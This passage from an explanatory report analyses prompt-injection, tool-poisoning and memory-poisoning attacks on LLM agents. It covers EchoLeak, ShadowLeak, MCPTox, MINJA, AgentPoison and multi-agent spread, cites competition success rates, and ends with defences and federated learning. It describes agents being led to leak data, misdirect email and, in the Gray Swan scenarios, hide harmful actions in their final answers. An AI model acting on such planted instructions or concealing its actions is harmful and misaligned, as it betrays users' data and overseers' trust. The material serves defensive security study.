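The attacker could not have marked that email as read, because only the user's account has the right to do so. The assistant had that right and used it for the attacker. As a researcher at the security company Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine in *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it holds authority from one person and someone else tricks it into using that authority. The mail server's access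 check doesn't help, because the command came from the authorised program.

The confused deputy problem predates language models, and programmers can usually fix ordinary cases. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the confusion arises from how they normally work. He suggests that designers assume the worst case, where an attacker can directly use every tool available to the model. For the email assistant, designers would ask what a stranger could do with access to the user's mailbox. Attackers can also plant instructions in a tool's description or an agent's long-term memory, which the next section covers.

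### Two flaws in commercial assistants

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Aim Security found the flaw and made it public in June 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an outsider could steal data from a Copilot session without the victim clicking on anything.

The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions to someone at the company. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions led it to collect other internal data and put that data in the web address of an image. The user's email or chat program then loaded the image automatically, and the request for the image sent the data outside the company.

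The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences: a classifier that checked for injected instructions, a filter that removed suspicious links from answers, and a list of sites the program was allowed to load content from. It got past the list by sending its request through a Microsoft service that was on it.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using it.

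The same paper describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An email with invisible text could make the agent look for sensitive messages, put the data in a web address and visit the attacker's website at that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers or network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, the paper reports no evidence of a campaign against the public.

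In both cases, the data left the system through an ordinary function, either loading an image or opening a web page. An operator who counts only "send email" as a way for data to leave would have missed these routes.

### AgentDojo and the public competitions

Researchers use test environments such as AgentDojo to measure how often attacks succeed, which individual flaws don't show. AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's malicious task, and the data that a tool returns contains instructions meant to divert the agent to the malicious one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a human competition that used AgentDojo and counted an attack only if the agent completed both tasks. The rule is demanding but sensible, since a user is more likely to notice an attack if the original task fails.

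A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as developers train new models and attackers find new methods. The company Gray Swan therefore runs public competitions with cash prizes, in which people write new attacks against current models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers supported both competitions below. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

| | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
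|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Usual test of success | The agent breaks a rule | The agent does harm and its final answer hides it |

In the first competition, attacks hidden in data succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports average success rates of 27.1 percent for these indirect attacks and 5.7 percent for direct ones. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. These are shares of user sessions, which probably explains why they are higher than the share of all attempts that succeeded, about 3.4 percent (62,000 of 1.8 million). Participants chose which route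 to try, so the direct and indirect attacks may also differ in other ways.

Every model in that competition broke every type of rule at least once. The organisers then kept 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the figures measure how well known attacks carry over to other models, and an attacker who starts from nothing would do worse.

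The competition of late 2025 tested three types of agent: those using tools such as shopping or health services (18 scenarios), those writing code (15), and those operating a screen with mouse and keyboard (8). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues excluded a first round of four scenarios from these results. Participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro successfully in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

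The figures leave out many harmful actions, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and also concealed it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3 percent of attempts. These higher rates are more relevant to an operator worried about a wrongly deleted file, since the file is gone whether or not the agent reports deleting it.

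However, the conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker who wants to hide a particular email would first have to find out that it exists. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, and they did not test attackers who adapt to an agent's replies over a longer conversation. They also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models. In a later test of Kimi K2, 30 percent of recorded attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35 percent without it.

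How well an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had first beaten. The researchers tested 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model against all the others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones therefore gives little evidence that it is secure, even if every attack fails. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so models from different companies share some weaknesses.

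Gray Swan has continued the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public contest against commercially sold agents. Such tests may answer one objection to the earlier rounds, that they mostly used simulated tools.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate of 1 percent sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

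P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts. Emailing an attack to many people also costs almost nothing. At the same rate, an attacker who sent one message to each of 10,000 users' assistants would succeed about 100 times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate in one of Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk.

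Real attempts are rarely independent, however. The next table compares the formula's prediction with what testers measured. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The others come from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each.

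| Model | Success at the first attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

For the two Claude models, the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. The per-attempt rate is an average over many scenarios, and a model may be weak in some and nearly immune in others. In the extreme case, a model that always follows the hidden instructions in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never in the rest has an attack success rate of 5 percent after one attempt and still 5 percent after a thousand.

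The formula's predictions are far too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. The testers revised the attack in response to what the agent did, rather than repeating it, so later attempts were better than the first. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven models on the first attempt, so a buyer who looked only at that rate would have thought it safer than Claude Sonnet 5. After revision, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded about twice as often as those on Sonnet 5.

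A real attacker is probably somewhere between these cases. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually doesn't see how it responds, which makes it harder to revise the attack. But many people use the same commercial products, so an attacker can buy one and practise on it first.

### What the developers report

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

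TechFeed reports that the benchmark covers 28 scenarios in programming, tool use and screen control and has 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US after Claude models had achieved nearly perfect scores on the older benchmark from the 2025 competition. The involvement of outside bodies counts in Anthropic's favour. But if testers use a fixed collection of attacks, as this description suggests, the result mostly shows how well those attacks carry over to Opus 5. An attacker who wrote new ones specifically for Opus 5 might do better, as happened with Sonnet 5 in the browsing tests.

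Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. The news site VentureBeat compared figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered that to 57.1 percent.

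VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against the later Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts on programming tasks, and in 2.09 percent with safeguards. The rate for Opus 4.6 was zero, but the increase is more likely due to different tests than to a weaker model, so readers can't track progress by comparing headline numbers from one card to the next.

Anthropic's best result is for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement over Opus 4.8, which, before safeguards were added, resisted attacks much less well in a browser than when programming. Still, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios, and real websites will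 differ from the test ones. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The 2025 competition showed the same pattern. All these models are already being replaced, and Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for 9 November 2026.

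### Training and detection

Developers can train a model to follow the operator first, then the user, and to treat everything else as material to read. They can also mark the untrusted text, which Microsoft calls spotlighting. Methods like these have probably produced much of the recent improvement. The recorded attacks from the 2025 competition succeeded 16 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

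Such gains seem to depend more on how a company trains its models than on the models' general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to injection (r = −0.31, which is not statistically significant for so few models). Attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2, though the two models had nearly the same score on that test.

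But training on attacks also has difficulties. The open models in the competition were less robust as a group than the Claude and GPT models, even though they included SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may consist of thousands of versions of a single attack, so a model trained on it may learn to resist little besides that attack.

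A detector is a separate program, often another language model, that checks incoming text for hidden instructions or checks the agent's planned actions. An operator can add one without retraining the main model. The safeguards that Anthropic tested with Opus 4.8 cut successful attacks on programming tasks by about 70 percent, though the published summaries don't separate the effect of detection from that of other measures. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attacks adapted to the defense defeated many detectors that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

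Detectors also make an agent less useful when they raise false alarms. If an assistant reads 200 harmless emails a day and its detector blocks 1 percent of them, the user loses two emails a day, perhaps for years before a real attack arrives. Lowering the false alarm rate usually lets more attacks through. A detector also can't block every command, because some genuine emails are full of instructions, such as a manager's list of tasks.

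David C also recommends watching for failed attacks. An attacker will probably need several tries, so a series of tool calls that fail or make no sense may be an early sign of an attack. Operators can only notice this if they log what the model read and which tools it called.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Designers of a third group of defences assume that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, so they aim to limit the consequences. Vassilev and colleagues give two examples: using several models with different permissions, and letting a model reach untrusted sources only through a narrow interface.

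CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops both ideas. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against rules before every action. For example, a rule can forbid sending a confidential file to an email address that came from a stranger's message.

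In the urgent-email example, the first model would write a program that opens the inbox, uses the second model to identify urgent messages, and shows the user the result. The program contains no step for marking emails as read, and the attacker's instruction reaches only the second model, which can't add one. CaMeL comes closer than training or detection to a parameterised query because its separation of instructions from data doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

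The drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the next step depends on the email, and a strict design will refuse or ask the user. A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore describes design patterns for different uses. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Like CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES tracks where information comes from and uses this to block injected actions.

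David C favours a simpler principle, from a discussion between two software developers, that a model reading someone's text should keep only the privileges that person has. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's mailbox, so an assistant that has read the email shouldn't have that right either. Following this principle strictly would stop the attack on the email assistant, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing the stranger's email with earlier ones, which is often why people want an assistant.

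Meta's "Rule of Two" turns a similar idea into a checklist. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. Copilot had all three at the time of EchoLeak, since it read emails from outsiders, had access to company documents and could make a program load an image from the web. But someone applying the rule would have had to recognise that loading an image counts as communicating with the outside.

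The table applies these designs to the assistant that checks for urgent emails.

| Design | What a hidden instruction can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Anything the assistant can do | Nothing |
| User approves each change | Get a change past a careless user | Time and attention |
| Rule of Two, with no changes or outside communication | Distort the summary | Help with marking and replying |
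| CaMeL | Distort the summary | Tasks in which an email decides the next step |

Asking the user for approval may work for rare and serious actions, such as a bank transfer. But if an assistant sorts hundreds of emails, people would soon approve everything without reading it. The Rule of Two and CaMeL don't rely on the user's attention, so they are the better choice wherever the task allows them.

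Neither of them protects the summary, which is also where models are weakest. In the browsing tests of *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks that only tried to change the agent's answer succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for attacks that tried to make it change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4 and 28.5 percent. An assistant that can't change anything in the mailbox can still leave the contract deadline out of its summary, and a user who relies on the summary will miss the deadline.

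## Tools, memory and other agents as entry points

Besides the web pages and emails an agent reads during a task, its prompt contains descriptions of its tools, notes from earlier sessions and, in some systems, messages from other agents. An attacker can plant text in any of these sources. They differ in who can write to them, how long the text stays there and whose access rights the attacker can use through it.

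### Tools that come with their own descriptions

Developers once had to write separate code to connect a model to each calendar, mail service or database. In late 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to make these connections. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of MCP servers appeared in less than a year.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as tools for sending and searching email. When the user's application connects, the server supplies each tool's name and a description in ordinary language, and the application puts both in the model's prompt. When the model picks a tool, the server runs it and returns the result. MCP also lets an agent ask for human approval before a sensitive operation, as Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025) note in *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*.

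A model chooses which tool to call by reading the tools' descriptions, so whoever writes a description writes part of the prompt. In a conventional program, the programmer chooses which function to call in advance, and a comment describing the function has no effect when the program runs. The security company Invariant Labs gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions.

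Suppose a user connects an assistant to a trustworthy mail server and to a stranger's server that tells the time. The time tool's description includes a rule that all outgoing email must go through the attacker's address "for security". When the user asks the assistant to email a colleague, the model calls the genuine mail tool but enters the attacker's address as the recipient. Restricting what the time tool can do wouldn't help, because it never runs. The attack uses the access rights that the user granted to the mail tool for good reasons.

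A tool description is in the prompt in every session until the user disconnects the server, whereas a malicious email has an effect only if the agent opens it. Users typically approve a server once, but the server can supply new descriptions each time the application connects. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a server that offered a harmless tool, then switched to a malicious description after the user approved it. The new description led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through the user's own WhatsApp connection.

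### How often poisoned descriptions work

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to the prompt, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool it tried to call. An attack counted only if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, though its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

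Across 20 model settings, the attack success rate averaged 36.5 percent, ranging from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14b with reasoning switched off to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 percent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the planted text.

Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, worked 46.7 percent of the time. Attacks that used a supposed background rule to make the model take an extra step, such as reading a secret key before any file operation, worked 26.7 percent of the time. The first type is probably harder for a model to notice because the user did ask for the action.

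The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence supports this more strongly for reasoning than for model size. Switching reasoning on raised the rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0 to 41.8 percent, and also raised it for the three larger Qwen3 models. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

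Attacks written for tool results almost never worked when moved into tool descriptions (0.1 percent at most, on two settings of Qwen3-8b). A tool result comes last in the prompt, so a bare command can be enough. A description sits among many others from the start, and it has to specify when to act and give a plausible reason. An agent that passes a test of injected results may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned descriptions. Crude wording can also backfire. One attention-grabbing label before the instruction cut the success rate of attacks that changed details from 47.7 to 6.4 percent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

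All the models tested in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have become much better at resisting instructions in tool results. It is unclear whether they resist poisoned descriptions equally well. The benchmark also scored attacks by the action the model chose, so an application that asked the user to confirm each call might have stopped some of them.

### Malicious packages and ordinary flaws

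Many security problems with agent tools have little to do with language models. A simple test is whether the attack would still work if a fixed script replaced the model.

By this test, the best-known malicious MCP package was ordinary malware. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service, had started to copy every email to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked normally. The copying was written into the package's code, so any program that used the package would have leaked its email. In July 2025, another security company, JFrog, had reported a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects applications to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer. Code review, updates and isolation help against such problems, but making a model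 better at resisting hidden instructions does not.

An attack that Invariant Labs published in May 2025 depends on a model reading text written by the attacker. The attacker posts an issue, which is a public comment on a software project, on the code-hosting site GitHub. When the project's owner asks an agent to go through the open issues, instructions in the attacker's issue lead it to copy information from the owner's private projects into the public one. GitHub's MCP server, which connects the agent to GitHub, works as designed throughout. The attack is possible because anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue and the agent can access both public and private projects.

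Skills combine the two kinds of problem. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain type of task. In February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most of them included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing malware. The malware is ordinary, but it gets onto the computer because a person or an agent follows written instructions, a step that a scanner checking only the scripts would miss.

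### How a planted memory acts later

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents save notes at the end of a session and search them at the start of the next. Xu and colleagues group attacks on these notes with the poisoning of document stores, and both are searched in much the same way. But the agent writes the notes itself, often from material that strangers supplied.

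Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the preference and forward every later invoice, even once the email is no longer in its prompt. Each time, the agent acts with whatever access it has at that point.

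Attackers already try to manipulate assistants' memory outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on businesses that do this for profit, so that the assistants recommend them.

The first well-known attack, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumes the most access. The attacker can write records directly into the agent's memory or document store and study the encoder used for search. The attacker computes a short string of words, the trigger, that moves any question containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The planted records lie in the same region, so questions with the trigger retrieve them and other questions don't.

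The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent, with 2 to 20 planted records. In trials with the trigger, the search returned only planted records 81.2 percent of the time on average, and the attack had its intended final effect 62.6 percent of the time. The abstract's success rate of over 80 percent matches only the first figure.

Even the lower figure may be too high for the question-answering agent. In one setting, a rival attack filled the search results with planted records in only 2.8 percent of trials but still scored 44.4 percent for final effect. The agent answered only about 60 percent of questions correctly without an attack, so some of its ordinary mistakes may have been counted as successful attacks. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the victim's question, a step the experiments did not test.

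The **MINJA** attack, introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), removed the need for direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions, but the attack works only if the agent keeps one memory for all users. Some workplace systems do this so that staff benefit from each other's work.

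Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent works through this and saves the question along with its own reasoning. The attacker repeats the process with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, and each time the agent finds its earlier reasoning in memory and imitates it. Eventually the memory holds normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B, and the agent retrieves them when a doctor asks about A.

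The attacker asked 10 or 15 questions per target, and the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2 percent of those questions. The attack succeeded on 76.8 percent of victims' later questions. That rate was 57.0 percent when the attack swapped one patient for another and 98.9 percent when it steered a GPT-4o shopping agent to a different product.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) poisons an agent's memory through a document that looks like ordinary project documentation. When the agent runs the code in the document, it writes 100 harmless records and 10 harmful ones into the agent's memory. The harmful records describe bad shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as methods that worked before. For 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them harmful.

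That share is striking for 10 records out of 110, but the experiment didn't measure whether the agent then took the shortcuts. The assumption about what the attacker can do is also odd, because an attacker who can get an agent to run arbitrary code could often steal files immediately, without waiting for a memory to take effect. The attacker gets in through an old software problem, though the lasting influence on later users is new.

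### Empty and well-used memories

Attacks on an agent's memory seem to work best when the memory is nearly empty. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a medical agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent against Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records added, those rates fell to 6.67 and 0 percent.

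This was a small study with one pair of patients and only two attack questions at first. Dong and colleagues found a weaker effect. When they raised the number of other users' harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent, but the rate for swapping medicines or products stayed above 80 percent. Their harmless questions never mentioned the victim, while two of the six records in the smaller study did. Genuine records on the same subject probably protect an agent much better than a large number of unrelated ones. New patients and new customers would then be the easiest targets, because they have few records of their own.

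Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems in conditions closer to daily use. The attacker added text to a single tool result and did nothing more. The agent, based on GPT-5.6-Luna, then did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. In some tests, a second model revised the text to suit each memory system before it was planted. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

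| Memory system | What it stores | Original text | Revised text | Mixed tasks after about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | Linked facts and full episodes | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core memory | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

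The last column reflects more than the effect of the earlier conversations, because those runs also mixed four types of task and the planted text concerned only one. But the history clearly mattered. With mixed tasks, Letta brought back the planted text in 55.7 percent of later tasks without the history and 7.9 percent with it. Low rates per task can still add up over a run. With Memora, the attack succeeded in at least one later task in 45 percent of the runs with a history.

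An operator who watches only the session in which the text arrives may see nothing wrong. With Graphiti and the revised text, the agent obeyed the text immediately in 4.3 percent of runs and in at least one later session in 30.1 percent.

Planted text is also harder to remove from an agent's memory than from a document store, where deleting the text ends the attack. When an agent acts on a planted memory, it may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes a second copy. With A-MEM and the revised text, 63 percent of the later tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy. *MemAudit* (2026) tries to identify, after harm has occurred, which stored records caused it.

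*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that security conflicts with usefulness, because saving and retrieving more helps an agent with long tasks but also gives an attacker more opportunities. Yang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Graphiti returns short facts and often leaves out the planted text, yet agents using it completed more tasks than those using any other memory system. But it was worse than A-MEM and Memora at recalling old conversations.

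### Messages between agents

Some systems divide work among several agents. Ferrag and colleagues describe two protocols, Agent-to-Agent (A2A) and the Agent Network Protocol, that let agents built by different developers find each other and cooperate. An agent using A2A publishes a card that describes its skills. If another agent's model reads the card to decide which agent to ask for help, a misleading card can work like a poisoned tool description.

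An agent that reads untrusted content can gain the use of another agent's access rights in two ways. A coordinating agent may hand its own credentials to a helper, which then reads untrusted web pages while holding rights it doesn't need. Or the helper may have few rights but send its findings to a coordinator that has many. In a travel assistant, for example, one agent might search the web while another holds the user's calendar and credit card. The first agent can't charge the card, but if text on a web page causes it to report that a hotel requires an immediate deposit, the second agent may pay it.

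Meta's Rule of Two, from the previous section, can miss this if designers apply it to each agent separately. The searching agent reads untrusted text but has no private data. The paying agent has private data and can spend money, but it seems to read only messages from a trusted agent. Together they have all three risky properties. The rule works only if the paying agent's designers treat the searching agent's messages as untrusted.

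In 2025, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested whether multi-agent systems resist attacks that their individual agents would resist. A browsing agent included malicious text from a web page in its report, and the coordinator then asked another agent to run code. With GPT-4o, web-based attacks got the system to run malicious code in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on how it coordinated its agents. Some attacks worked even though the individual agents refused the same harmful request. Each agent received a reasonable message from another agent, and none checked where the request originated.

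The largest experiment on how attacks spread between agents is Agent Smith, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024. They simulated up to a million agents that could process images, and put one manipulated image in one agent's memory. The agents chatted in random pairs and showed each other images from memory. After about 30 rounds, nearly all of them had the image in memory and behaved harmfully.

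Few companies run a system like the one in this experiment, where the agents were all copies of one open model, LLaVA-1.5, and any agent could interact with any other. Most business systems have a handful of agents with fixed roles, so an attack soon runs out of new agents to reach. The experiment by Triedman and colleagues is more realistic because it used existing open-source frameworks and a short chain of agents, though the researchers supplied the malicious pages. Neither experiment measures how likely an outbreak is in a deployed system.

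Whether an attack keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each affected agent goes on to affect. Suppose each affected agent sends the attacker's text to four others and then forgets it, and each recipient has a 20 percent chance of passing it on. Each affected agent then produces 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new ones on average, so the attack dies out. At 30 percent it produces 1.2, and the attack grows. If agents save the text in memory, they keep sending it in later tasks, so even a low probability may be enough for the attack to grow. Shared memory can increase the spread further, because one record can reach every agent that searches it. Srivastava and He name this as an untested risk of their own attack, because several agents in the MetaGPT framework can read the same memory.

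### What the matching controls leave open

An application can pin a tool by storing a fingerprint of its description and code when the user approves it, and asking for approval again if either changes. This stops the switch that Invariant Labs demonstrated. It doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, or if the tool runs on someone else's server, where the operator can change the code without changing the description. Signed packages let the application check who published a tool, but the developer of postmark-mcp published the harmful version too, so a signature on it would have been valid.

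Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do once it follows a hidden instruction. In the GitHub attack, a credential for only the public project would have prevented the agent from accessing the private ones. A credential that expires after ten minutes also reduces what a thief can do with a stolen copy. Expiry does little against a planted memory, because the record remains when the agent receives a new credential for its next task. Narrow credentials also don't stop the invoice attack, which requires only the permission to send invoices that the agent needs for its job.

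The most effective step against MINJA is to keep each user's memory records separate. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking the agent questions. Separation doesn't stop malicious text that arrives in the user's own email. Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o screen incoming questions for potential risks. In the attacks that swapped patients, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. For the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 attack questions.

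Recording where each memory came from, as in a document store, is more promising, because the software can then refuse to treat a "preference" from a stranger's email as the user's own. This is difficult in memory systems that summarise and merge records, because one note may combine the user's words with the stranger's. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record of a task it has completed and ignore unsigned ones. They haven't tested this, but it should block records that outside code writes directly into memory, as in MemoryGraft. In MINJA, however, the agent itself produces the false record and would sign it.

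Checking records one by one can also miss attacks such as EvoBreak, described in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), which uses several tasks and records that each look harmless and do damage only in combination. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the defence A-MemGuard compares records to find those whose reasoning differs from the rest, so it cannot work in systems that store only facts. *SMSR* (2026) offers a certified defence, which puts a mathematical bound on the attack, and describes the countermeasures in earlier attack papers as rules of thumb.

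Authentication between agents stops an outsider from impersonating one of them and lets an operator trace a message afterwards. In the travel example, the searching agent would sign its report about the deposit, and the paying agent could verify that the report came from the searching agent and wasn't altered on the way. But the signature wouldn't show whether a web page had misled the searching agent before it signed. To guard against that, the paying agent would need a record of which parts of the report came from the web, and a rule that such text can't trigger a payment without the user's consent.

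## Participants who corrupt a federated model

In federated learning, outside participants help train the model, so an attacker among them can change the model itself, whereas the attacks described so far change the input to a finished model.

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word would learn most from what people type, but few people want to send their messages to the keyboard's maker. Federated learning leaves the messages on the phones. Each phone, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model, called an update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the bank WeBank as applications of the method.

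### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually going through the data several times.
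3. Each client sends back its new version of the model, or the difference from the old one.
4. The server averages these versions, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round from the result.

The formula for the average is

w_new = Σ (d_k / d) · w_k

Here w_k is the version from client k, d_k is the number of training examples on that client, and d is the total number of examples across all clients in the round.

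The server accepts both w_k and d_k without checking them. To check an update, it would have to repeat the training on the client's data, which the client keeps private. McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates as a practical problem but left them out of their study.

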